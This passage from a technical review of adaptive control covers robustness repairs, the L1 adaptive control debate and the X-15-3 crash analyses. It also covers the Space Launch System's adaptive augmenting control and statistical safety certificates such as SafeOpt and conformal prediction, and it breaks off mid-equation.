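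Limits chosen without this knowledge can be too wide or too tight. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, tested the Rohrs plant and warned that wide limits on the gains can leave it unstable and tight ones can make it perform poorly. Projection is still used. *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems with Experimental Validation* (2026) uses it to keep the estimates bounded in a neural-network controller tested on a quadcopter.

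### Normalisation and slow adaptation

The effect of unmodeled dynamics grows with the signals that drive them, so it can't be treated as a disturbance with a fixed bound. Normalisation divides the learning rule by a measure of the signals' size. The unmodeled effect is bounded relative to that measure, so leakage, a dead zone or projection can then handle it.

Normalisation alone does not stop drift. In the reactor, y²/(1 + y²) nearly equals y² when y is small, so the gain reaches 16.2 at about the same time as before.

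Normalisation also slows learning when errors are large, which can let them grow much larger in an unstable plant. One example is the reactor with a = 3 and no lags or disturbance, starting 4 degrees above target with k = 0. Under the original rule, the temperature peaks at 5 degrees above target. Under the normalised rule, k can rise by at most 1 per hour, so it needs more than three hours to reach 3. Integrating the equations gives a peak of 371 degrees above target. The temperature then returns to the target, consistent with the stability theorem. Making the normalised rule learn ten times as fast would reduce the peak to 6.4 degrees.

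Slow adaptation has the same drawback. With k′ = gy² and a starting gain of zero, the square of the peak is

y₀² + a²/g,

where y₀ is the starting deviation. With g = 0.01, the same reactor peaks at 30 degrees. Slow learning suits plants that are already stable, where averaging can show which commands are safe. It only postpones drift caused by a constant disturbance.

### What the robust theorems promise

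The proof for leakage shows what these repairs can guarantee. Let the reactor have no lags, and use the same function as before, V = y²/2 + (k − k*)²/2 with k* = a + 1. Leakage changes its derivative to

V′ = −y² + yd − sk(k − k*).

The last term is strongly negative when k is far from k*, so V falls whenever y or k is large enough. This keeps both bounded despite the disturbance. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2011) gives the same argument for plants with several measured states.

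This equation limits both the average deviation and its peak. Averaged over a long time, y² is at most d² + sk*²/2. With d = 0.5 and s = 0.001, the root-mean-square deviation is at most 0.50 degrees, and this limit grows roughly in proportion to the disturbance. The limit on the peak is much weaker. V eventually falls below about (d²/s + k*²)/2, which still allows a deviation of 16 degrees and a gain of 18. The actual reactor settles at 0.08 degrees with a gain of 7. The proof alone does not rule out gains above 16.2, so an engineer could not use it to show that the lags are harmless.

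Robustness theorems generally assume a bound on the disturbance and on the mismatch between the plant and the model class, and conclude that the signals stay bounded and that the average error grows with the mismatch. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* assumes that the unmodeled term is at most δ times the sum of one and the size of the signals. If δ is small enough, the long-run average squared tracking error differs from the noise variance by at most a constant times a power of δ. The designer has to justify δ before the system runs, and the learning does not estimate it.

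A controller can be guaranteed to keep its signals bounded and still behave badly. Praly's controller already included normalisation and projection, and a 1986 theorem guaranteed bounded signals and limited its mean-square output in proportion to the disturbance. It still drifted and burst, and Praly concluded that "bounded" does not mean "stable" or "satisfactory". Praly tried adding a dead zone, probing, and building a model of the disturbance into the controller. For a constant disturbance, the built-in model removes both the error and the bursts, but only if it is exact. If it is slightly wrong, the oscillations probably persist, though they may be smaller.

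Most of the robustness proofs of the 1980s and 1990s were local or semi-global, or required rich commands. Matsutani and colleagues used projection to prove boundedness from any starting state of the plant. Projection keeps the parameters bounded however large the errors are, so the rest of the loop can be analysed as a linear system with varying but bounded coefficients. The proof requires that every state of the modeled plant is measured, that the unknown parameters lie in a known box, and that the neglected part is small enough. For example, suppose the desired response is y′ = −y + r, where r is the command, and the feedback gain is capped at 4. If the plant receives an extra fraction ε of the input through a single neglected lag, the last condition becomes ε < 1/4, however fast the lag is.

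The Rohrs plant does not fit this form. Its neglected poles block fast inputs, whereas the neglected part in the theorem adds a term to the input, and that term fades at high frequencies. Matsutani and colleagues also found their condition for a pure time delay quite restrictive, since it essentially requires the plant to be stable without control. The 2013 theorem by Hussain and colleagues does cover the Rohrs plant. It applies to first-order plants with a known bound on the parameter *a*, and it requires the loop to be stable for every *a* within that bound when the gain is held at its cap. The layer in which projection slows the gain must also meet a condition that depends on the neglected dynamics.

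### Bounded but very large

A theorem that guarantees bounded signals still permits huge transients. The normalised reactor that reached 371 degrees complied with its theorem throughout.

A global result may give only a very loose bound on the peak error, as the constants in the proof by Hussain and colleagues show. Suppose the reactor has its two lags, a = 1, a learning rate of 1 and a command of one degree. The desired response is y′ = −y + r, and projection starts to slow the gain at 3 and stops it at 4. The bound their formulas give on the tracking error is then above 100 degrees. Without the lags, and starting from a gain of zero, the Lyapunov function would limit the error to 2 degrees. The true error with the lags may be close to 2 degrees, but the theorem does not prove it.

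A better proof could reduce some of these constants but would not remove all of the difficulty. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* proves that if the inputs are unconstrained, arbitrarily small disturbances or unmodeled dynamics can cause bursts. In the worst case, the long-run error grows in proportion to the size of the set of possible parameters, so widening the set to be sure it includes the right value also makes the worst burst larger.

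Switching schemes have a similar trade-off. Rosa and colleagues' scheme disqualifies a controller if the measured signals have not shrunk enough after a trial period. On the Rohrs plant with a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, it found a stabilising controller after two switches. They warn that a long trial period protects good controllers from disqualification but leaves bad ones connected for longer, so the transients may be unreasonable in practice even though the output stays bounded.

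*Adaptive Control with Set-Point Tracking and Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (2025) reports that some recent discrete-time controllers have stronger bounds: they achieve exponential stability and a "linear-like convolution bound". Under this bound, the limits on the effects of the starting state and of each past disturbance shrink by a fixed factor at each step. This limits the signals at every moment and implies tolerance to some parameter change and unmodeled dynamics. The bound still contains a constant multiplier, and a large multiplier would again permit a large peak.

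### L1 adaptive control and its critics

Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced L1 adaptive control in 2006 to guarantee transient behavior directly. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) argue that leakage and e-modification deal with drift but leave the deeper problem from the Rohrs paper unsolved, since the controller can still demand corrections faster than the hardware can deliver. Their design lets the estimator learn as fast as the computer allows and puts a low-pass filter between the estimate and the plant.

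For the reactor without lags or disturbance, write the plant as y′ = −y + u + θy, where θ = a + 1 is unknown. A predictor runs alongside it:

ŷ′ = −ŷ + u + θ̂y.

The estimate follows θ̂′ = −Γy(ŷ − y), with a very large learning rate Γ. A standard controller would apply u = −θ̂y at once. The L1 controller moves u towards that value at a limited speed κ:

u′ = −κ(u + θ̂y).

The input u enters the plant and the predictor equally, so it cancels from the equation for the prediction error. If the magnitude of θ is at most 2, this error stays below 4/√Γ, or 0.04 degrees for Γ = 10,000. The designer must also choose κ to satisfy a condition on the L1 norm, the largest possible ratio of a system's peak output to its peak input. For this reactor, the condition is κ > 2. The designer can then use the theory to calculate limits on the transients in advance, even if the commands are not rich.

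Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, question whether the learning contributes anything. The plant's equation says that θy = y′ + y − u. If the estimate is perfect, substituting this into the filter gives

u′ = −κ(y′ + y),

so u is −κ times y plus −κ times the accumulated y. This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller with fixed gains, and it does not contain θ. Ortega and Panteley prove that the L1 controller always equals such a PI controller plus a term from the estimation error, and that this term goes to zero if the signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the PI controller does not stabilise the plant, the L1 controller does not either. Their proof covers linear plants with all states measured and a known input effect.

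The PI controller works well on the original reactor. Its integral part cancels the constant disturbance, no gain drifts, and with both lags the loop is stable for κ between 1.3 and 12.3. But with a = 3, no value of κ stabilizes the loop unless the designer specifies a slower response. Ortega and Panteley point to the underlying conflict as a weakness of the method: the filter has to be fast to control an unstable plant but slow to tolerate neglected lags.

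In *L1-Adaptive control* (2014), Petros Ioannou and six co-authors, among them Annaswamy and Narendra, compared the method with standard adaptive control on a simple plant. They found that the filter worsened the bounds on performance and stability margin. The high learning rates could also cause numerical instability and reduce robustness to unmodeled dynamics. *What is L1 adaptive control* adds that filters were not new in adaptive control and calls the comparisons favouring L1 misleading.

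Hovakimyan's group rejected the theoretical claims in these criticisms, but its earlier work had acknowledged a close relation to fixed controllers. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* says that in one limiting case the controller "degenerates into robust design". In *Filter Design for L1 Adaptive Output–Feedback Controller*, Kim, Kharisov and Hovakimyan use the fact that the reference controller behind their guarantees is equivalent to a disturbance observer, which estimates a disturbance and cancels it. The 2006 paper stresses that the controller sends different signals to plants with different θ, but so does a PI controller, because its output depends on the plant through the feedback.

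Ortega and Panteley's proof convincingly shows where the stability comes from for the plants it covers. It does not count against successful applications, which they attribute to the well-known robustness of PI control. Someone approving a controller may welcome the resemblance to PI control, because standard stability margins apply to a fixed linear controller. But the guarantee then covers only plants that one fixed controller could already stabilise.

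Recent work uses L1 control as a layer beneath learned or uncertain models. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses the filter to keep high-frequency estimation noise out of the control signal. *L1-DRAC* (2025) bounds how far the real probability distribution of a system's states can move from the predicted one. In *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026) pass such a bound to a planner, which chooses actions that are safe for every distribution within it. The planner's guarantee therefore depends on the assumptions about the plant used to derive the bound.

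### Repairs without known bounds

A series of recent papers tries to eliminate the need for prior bounds. Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression (DADS) combines a dead zone with nonlinear damping, which is feedback that grows faster than linearly with the error. *Robust output stability and input-to-output stability based on output dissipation* (2025) writes out the DADS controller for a plant that includes the reactor as a special case. The gain grows with eᶻ, where z rises only while y²/2 exceeds a chosen ε, so learning stops once the deviation is below √(2ε).

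Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) prove in *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* that the gain stays bounded and the error eventually falls to the chosen level. The designer does not need to know a bound on the disturbance or the unknown parameters. Some of the plant's dynamics may also be unmodeled and unmeasured, and the strength of their effect on the plant may be unknown.

The theorem allows the unmodeled part to respond to the plant's state, but not directly to the control input. Lags in the heating and cooling do respond directly to the input, so the theorem does not cover the reactor. If the designer chose a final deviation of 0.03 degrees, the controller would have to raise its effective gain to 17.7 to hold the temperature there against d = 0.5, but the loop would become unstable at a gain of 16.2.

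Karafyllis, Aslanidis and Krstic (2026), in *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems*, extend the method to chains of states in which each state drives the one before it and the input drives the last. The strength of each link may be unknown and may change over time, but the designer must know its sign and certain functions that bound how strongly the parts interact. The reactor with its two lags is such a chain. But the controller needs measurements of every state in the chain, so the engineer would have to know that both lags exist and install sensors for them.

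## Adaptive controllers in aircraft and industry

On 15 November 1967, NASA's X-15-3, an experimental aircraft with an adaptive controller, crashed, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only accident to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. The crash became a standard warning against adaptive control, but investigators have disagreed about how much the adaptation contributed to it.

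### How the MH-96 set its gains

The X-15 rocket plane flew in dense air, where a small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply, and in the thin air near the top of a high flight, where the same movement did almost nothing. Two of the three aircraft had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third had Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which changed its gains automatically in flight.

The MH-96 compared the rotation rate the pilot commanded with the measured rate, and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability. A filter picked out oscillations in the frequency band where instability would first appear, and a "gain changer" lowered the gain when they exceeded a preset size. The MH-96 relied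 on the assumption that an oscillation appears in that band if, and only if, the gain is too high, rather than on an estimated model of the aircraft.

The assumption often failed. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contain the same frequencies and pushed the gain too low. Slack in the control linkages hid small oscillations, so the gain drifted too high in quiet conditions. When a disturbance took up the slack, the controls shook briefly. This resembles the bursting of self-tuning controllers. Engineers stopped most of the shaking by slowing the electric servos to match the tail surfaces, which could move no faster than 26° per second, and by making the gain fall more quickly.

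Pilots rarely noticed a wrong gain. They rated the X-15-3 about as highly as the fixed-gain aircraft in dense air, and higher at the edge of the atmosphere. But there were warnings. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll and the pitch commands were already moving them as fast as they could go. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reconstructs a 1962 flight on which Neil Armstrong lost control during re-entry. The roll controller was oscillating 30 seconds before the aircraft skipped back off the atmosphere.

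### The last flight

A minute after Adams's release, the motor of an experiment in the wing-tip pod began to arc in the thin air, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh describe in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* how the noise repeatedly drove the gains below their proper level. The MH-96 also used its average gain to switch the steering jets, which replace the tail surfaces where there is too little air. It turned them on at 90% of maximum gain and off at 60%. The noise therefore kept the jets off most of the time above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

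Adams switched to manual control of the jets, apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and turned the aircraft sideways to its path. It entered a spin at about 240,000 feet. It came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet with the controller's gains at maximum, and the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their top speed. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, puts the aircraft's breakup 17 seconds later.

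### Competing explanations

Thompson and Welsh thought that large commands and fast rotation had masked the oscillation that normally lowered the gain. They listed other causes, including the slow actuators and the shared control surfaces, but insisted that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", since it was supposed to work despite such limits. They also doubted that aircraft needed adaptive control, because the fixed-gain X-15s had handled well at speeds above Mach 6.

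In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to reproduce the accident in simulation. They rebuilt the MH-96 from published descriptions and modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, dived, spun and developed the oscillation. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof, the aircraft recovered. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

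The simulation shows one way an MH-96 could lose an aircraft, but probably not the way it happened. Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded data from the crash were unavailable and worked from radio transcripts, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the gain and a tail servo in 1970. Those traces and the later investigations point to noise, inactive jets and a misread display rather than a crippled control surface. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one did. The modern controller's proof covers lost effectiveness and limits on how far a surface can move, which *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) calls "magnitude saturation". The real surfaces had reached a limit on how fast they could move, which the proof omits, so it cannot support the claim about 200 flights.

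The NASA Engineering and Safety Center reopened the X-15 case in a 2014 review. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) found from reconstructed flight data that electrical, flight-control and instrument failures had combined. In a 2017 *Journal of Aircraft* article, Orr concluded that adaptation was not a causal factor in the oscillation and blamed a filter whose designers had ignored how the actuator behaves at its rate limit.

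A rough calculation shows that the rate limit adds lag when motions are large. The surfaces swung through 20° at 26° per second, so a full cycle took about 1.5 seconds. At that frequency, a surface can follow a sine-wave command of up to 6° either way without hitting the limit. If the command swings 15° either way, the surface moves in a sawtooth and lags by an extra 48°, but launch-vehicle designers typically require a loop to tolerate only about 30° of extra lag. A filter that leaves enough margin for small motions can therefore fail when the motions are large. Engineers can calculate this lag for each amplitude with describing functions, a method from the early twentieth century that Orr's team used on the X-15. In an article by NASA (2015), Orr remarked that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem.

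In their reanalysis, Barshi and colleagues name two main causes: managers had not required tests of the experiment's hardware at high altitude, and neither the cockpit nor ground control alerted Adams to the malfunctions. But they list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain among the contributing factors. They also conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96.

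These findings are compatible. A fixed controller with the same filter and high gain would be open to the same oscillation, so the flaw was not in the learning, although the adaptation did raise the gain to that level. The crash is good evidence that designers can overlook real behaviour with fatal results. It is weak evidence about learning, and no evidence against stability theorems, because the MH-96 had no such theorem. The accident count adds little, because the X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights. If all three aircraft had been equally risky per flight, the single fatal accident would have had about a one-in-three chance of happening to it.

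Orr also had a stake in the question as a designer of the adaptive controller for NASA's next large rocket. But in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* (2012), Orr and VanZwieten still said that saturated electronics had disabled the gain changer, so Orr changed the explanation after studying the flight.

### Automatic tuning in industry

Factories adopted adaptive control in the 1980s, when microprocessors made it cheap. Åström estimated in 1989 that adaptation and automatic tuning were used in more than 100,000 control loops, a small fraction of all industrial loops. Some systems had run for over ten years. Ship autopilots were becoming adaptive, and more than 4,000 dialysis systems from the Swedish company Gambro used an adaptive controller.

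Some products, such as Asea's Novatune of 1982, were self-tuning regulators, which kept adapting as long as they ran. Others tuned the controller only when an operator asked. A relay auto-tuner, for example, briefly replaces the controller with a switch that pushes the plant's output up when it is below target and down when it is above. The plant settles into a small oscillation at roughly the frequency where its phase lag is 180°.

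This experiment would show the reactor's stability limit. With a = 1 and the two neglected lags, a relay that switches the input between +1 and −1 degree per hour makes the temperature swing about 0.079 degrees above and below its midpoint every 42 minutes. The limit on the gain is about 4/(π × 0.079), or 16.2. The engineer doesn't need a model of the lags, because the experiment measures their effect. A common rule then sets the gain at half the limit, here 8.1, and the tuning ends.

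The MH-96 searched for the same limit but kept its gain there. A relay tuner sets the gain below the limit and then stops adjusting it, so the gain cannot drift afterwards, but someone has to repeat the test if the plant changes. Åström observed that automatic tuning was often sufficient without true adaptation.

Industrial controllers also needed prior knowledge, even though they were adaptive. Users had to supply time scales, delays and signal ranges, and most products had more than three settings to choose. Manufacturers soon added a "pre-tune" mode to help users get this information. Åström thought special-purpose systems had an advantage, because their designers knew the plant well enough to build good safety nets around the learning.

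### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket designed to carry crews towards the Moon, has an adaptive element that descends from the MH-96. Engineers certify such rockets largely by their gain and phase margins, which measure how much extra gain or lag a control loop can tolerate. These margins are defined for a linear loop with fixed settings. Orr and VanZwieten argue that this rules out many adaptive methods, which look like a "black box" to a cautious engineer because their stability analyses either are intractable for a detailed model of a rocket or cannot be translated into margins.

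Their design therefore keeps an ordinary fixed controller and multiplies its output by a single number K for each axis. In their example, K = 0.5 + k, where k adapts between 0 and 1.5, so K always lies between 0.5 and 2. The learning rule has the form

k′ = c₁(1 − k/1.5)e² − c₂ks − c₃(K − 1),

where e measures the error relative to a reference model, s measures fast oscillations in the steering commands, and the c's are positive constants.

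The first term raises the gain while there is an error, as the reactor's rule did, but it shrinks as K approaches 2. The second lowers the gain when the loop starts to oscillate. The third is leakage, but it pulls K towards 1 rather than zero, and so towards the fixed controller engineers have already checked.

Certification requirements also determine the range of K. Designers typically require the loop to stay stable if the gain doubles or halves. If the rocket matches its model, any constant K in this range therefore keeps it stable, and engineers can verify this with the usual margins. The check does not cover a K that changes quickly or a rocket with smaller margins than expected. In those cases, stability depends on the second term reducing the gain soon enough. Orr and VanZwieten allow an upper limit on K slightly beyond the nominal stability limit so that the controller can compensate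 for a fault that weakens the steering.

In 2012 they thought that digital filters, which do not saturate as the MH-96's electronics did, would help eliminate the X-15's failure. If the actuator's rate limit caused the failure instead, digital filters alone would not have prevented it. The bound on K is useful under either explanation.

The case for adding adaptation came partly from a review of launches from 1990 to 2002, which suggested that more advanced guidance and control might have mitigated 41% of the failures. *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* reports that the rocket's fixed controller met every stability criterion, but with little margin to spare.

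By 2013 the adaptive part was the only component of the autopilot for NASA's Space Launch System rocket that had not flown, according to *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*. NASA tested it that year on an F/A-18 jet, using software that made the jet pitch as slowly as the rocket would. The jet flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, including extreme failure scenarios. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) follows the controller to its first launch, on the Artemis I mission in November 2022.

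### Reading the field record

Artemis I is weak evidence about the adaptive element because the launch went almost exactly as planned. The design keeps K close to 1 as long as the fixed controller performs adequately, so a smooth launch barely tests the learning. The F/A-18 flights tested it harder because engineers chose scenarios in which it had to act. But the jet imitated the engineers' model of the rocket, so these flights could not reveal behaviour that the model left out.

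Industrial figures show that adaptive controllers can run for years on plants their designers understand, but these figures cover installations, not failures. An operator may switch a poorly performing loop back to manual without leaving a public record, and companies have little reason to publish such cases.

Adaptation can also hide a controller's faults from the people using it. In 65 flights, NASA recorded two persistent failures that affected the X-15 controller's performance, and the pilot noticed only one. Maintenance technicians found eight more failed components after landing. The duplicate channels and the changing gain had compensated for these failures so well that no pilot reported them.

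A clean record is also evidence only about the conditions it covers. The X-15-3 had flown 64 times without a fatal accident. The experiment that started the trouble had caused no problems on earlier flights at lower altitudes, and managers had approved it for all flight conditions. Adams's flight was the first to run the experiment's motor at high altitude, where the air was thin enough for the motor to arc.

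## Statistical safety certificates for learned models

A statistical certificate turns a finite set of measurements into a statement about risk, such as "with 99% probability, this search will never try an unsafe setting". The X-15-3's 64 flights without a fatal accident gave no such figure for the next flight. To cover cases outside the measurements, each certification method adds an assumption that the same measurements cannot confirm.

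| Method | What the certificate limits | What the data cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process bounds | The distance between an unknown function and its estimate | The function is no more complex than an assumed limit B |
| Robust control from finite data | The error in the coefficients of a linear model | The real system is linear |
| Conformal prediction | How often a check or prediction fails | Future cases come from the same source as the recorded ones |

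### Gaussian-process bounds

Suppose an engineer is tuning a controller by trial. Each setting x has a safety margin f(x) and is safe if f(x) is zero or more. The engineer has tried only a few settings and needs to know how low f could be at the others.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) for every setting and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the settings already tried. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that describes how closely f(x) should resemble f(x′), and the kernel determines how quickly σ grows with distance. The safety bound is

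|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x),

and it has to hold for all settings and throughout the search with probability 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

The second term covers measurement noise. R is an upper limit on the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the estimate assumes, and K is the matrix of kernel values for the settings tried so far. B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a measure of complexity that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The designer has to supply B.

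### One step of a safe search

Safe Bayesian optimisation uses such bounds to look for the best setting without trying an unsafe one. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt (2015), starts from a setting the engineer knows to be safe. At each step it computes the lower limit μ − βσ and the upper limit μ + βσ, and uses the lower limit to enlarge its set of safe settings. It then considers the safe settings that could be the best or could help enlarge the set, tries the one with the widest gap between its limits, and updates μ and σ with the result.

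Take the kernel e^(−(x−x′)²/2) and settings from zero upwards, and suppose that a noise-free trial at x = 0 gave f = 1. Then μ(x) = e^(−x²/2), σ(x) = √(1 − e^(−x²)) and β = B. The lower limit stays above zero up to

x = √(ln(1 + 1/B²)).

Let the true function be f(x) = (1 − 3x)e^(−x²/2), which is negative for x > 1/3. For this kernel, the norm of (p + qx)e^(−x²/2) is √(p² + q²), so the norm of f is √10 ≈ 3.16.

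| Assumed B | Settings certified as safe | Setting tried next | Predicted range there | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 to 1.79 | −0.37 |
| 3.16 | Up to 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 to 1.91 | 0.07 |
| 20 | Up to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 2.00 | 0.85 |

With B = 2, the algorithm certifies an unsafe setting and tries it at the first step. The engineer could not have foreseen this from the trial at zero, because (1 − cx)e^(−x²/2) fits that trial for every c. Functions of arbitrarily large norm fit any finite set of trials, so the data can show that B is too small but never that it is large enough.

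The calculation follows a version of SafeOpt that is popular in robotics and relies on the lower limit alone. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, a 2016 paper on tuning robots, proves safety for any function whose norm is below B, even one picked by an adversary. The original SafeOpt also uses a limit L on the slope of f. It certifies a new setting if the lower limit at some setting already in the safe set, minus L times the distance between the two, is above zero. A correct L does not make up for a B that is too small, because the lower limit at the setting in the safe set may come from the model rather than from a trial.

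### How often a wrong bound fails

Fiedler and colleagues report that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. To measure the effect, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run and an allowed failure probability of 1%.

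| Setting | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 |
| B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 |

In the row for B = 2.5, the failure rate averaged over all 100 functions is below 1%, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately. An engineer has only one plant, and if it happened to be the worst function, about one run in seven would include an unsafe trial. A generous B prevents this, but when B was twice the true norm, most searches could not begin.

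In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable B from what they usually know about a plant. Their alternative, LoSBO, uses only the slope limit L and a limit E on the noise. After a trial with result y, it certifies every setting whose distance d from the trial satisfies y − E − L × d ≥ 0. In the example above, the slope never exceeds 3.1, so the noise-free trial at zero correctly certifies settings up to 0.32.

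LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the same test and was nearly always able to start. But the experimenters computed L from the true function, which an engineer wouldn't know. With L = 2, LoSBO would certify settings up to 0.5 in the example and fail just as SafeOpt did with B = 2. L has the advantage of a physical meaning, so an engineer can sometimes derive it from physics or a detailed simulation.

Others have tried to estimate B from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it during the search. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and tests the algorithm on a real inverted pendulum. Functions with a much larger norm also fit any given data set, so any such guarantee needs a further assumption about which functions are likely. This assumption may be easier to defend than a single number for B,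 but the trials cannot confirm it either.

### Robust control from finite data

Engineers who expect a plant to be roughly linear can use a simpler method. They estimate the coefficients of a linear model from experiments, calculate how far the estimates could be from the truth, and design one controller that works for every model within that range.

Suppose the model is x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The engineer repeatedly starts the plant at x = 0.5 or x = −0.5, applies no input and records the next state. Least squares then gives an estimate of a with a standard error of

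0.1/√(sum of the squared starting states).

After 400 experiments the standard error of the estimate is 0.01, so the 95% range for a is the estimate plus or minus 0.02. Under the control u = −kx, the closed loop is x(t+1) = (a − k)x(t) + noise, which is stable if a − k lies between −1 and 1. If k equals the estimate, a − k is at most 0.02 in size for every model in the range, so the margin looks very large.

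For plants with several states, the engineer bounds the errors in the matrices A and B, then computes the controller with the best worst-case performance over all matrices within those bounds. The bounds typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of experiments.

Now let the real plant contain a small cubic term:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.1x(t)³ + u(t) + noise.

At x = ±0.5, the cubic term acts exactly like an extra 0.025 in a, so the estimate settles at 1.225. The linear model fits all the experiments, and the residuals look like pure noise. With 40,000 experiments, the range shrinks to 1.225 ± 0.002, and the certificate looks stronger.

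With k = 1.225, the real closed loop without noise is

x(t+1) = −0.025x(t) + 0.1x(t)³.

Starting at 3, the state falls to 2.6, 1.7 and 0.5. Starting at 3.3, where the certificate predicts a next state within 0.007 of zero, the state rises to 3.5, 4.2 and 7.5 and keeps growing. The bound correctly covered the sampling error, but error from the form of the model destabilised the plant.

Experiments at larger states would reveal the cubic term, but at 3 they would come close to the edge of the stable region. The engineer can also use outside knowledge to widen the range. At each state up to 3, the plant's next state matches that of a linear model with some a between 1.2 and 2.1. These values are all within 1 of k, so the same calculation certifies the controller for starting states up to 3. The upper value of 2.1 has to come from physics or another test, as does the limit on unmodeled behaviour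 in the robust theorems of adaptive control.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works without a model of the plant, but it needs recorded cases that are exchangeable with future ones, meaning that every ordering of the past and future cases together is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but readings from a sensor that slowly warms up are not, because high readings are more likely to come late.

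Suppose a filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses actions that score at or above a threshold. An engineer collects 19 actions that led to a collision and will tolerate a 10% chance of letting a dangerous action through. The engineer sets the threshold at the second-lowest of the 19 scores. A new dangerous action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and it gets through only if it lands in one of the lowest two, so the chance is 2/20, or 10%. This chance stays the same even if the scores predict danger poorly, although a poor filter refuses more safe actions.

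With n scores and an allowed rate δ, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses 598 dangerous actions and a rate of 2%, so the threshold is the 11th-lowest score.

The promised rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. A set of 19 scores has about an 8% chance of giving a true failure rate above 20%. Larger sets reduce this risk.

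A controller that reacts to the scores can break exchangeability. Suppose a threshold calibrated on randomly chosen actions lets through 2% of dangerous ones. A planner then compares 20 candidate actions and submits the one with the lowest danger score. If all 20 are dangerous and their scores are independent, the submitted action has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of getting through. Picking the lowest score selects for errors in the score, much as training a policy in a world model selects for errors in the model.

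Even without such a search, a controller changes which situations arise. A robot that brakes whenever its filter is triggered will visit states that never occurred in the recorded runs, and those states may have different scores. Engineers often calibrate on whole runs instead of single steps, which deals with the dependence between neighbouring steps but doesn't help if the new controller produces different runs.

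### Safety filters inside a world model

Many hazards, such as spilling liquid, are easy to recognise in a camera image but hard to describe in equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore computes unsafe regions inside a world model. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and the world model predicts the next z for any action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

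The filter needs to know about failures that are coming as well as those already visible. It uses a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

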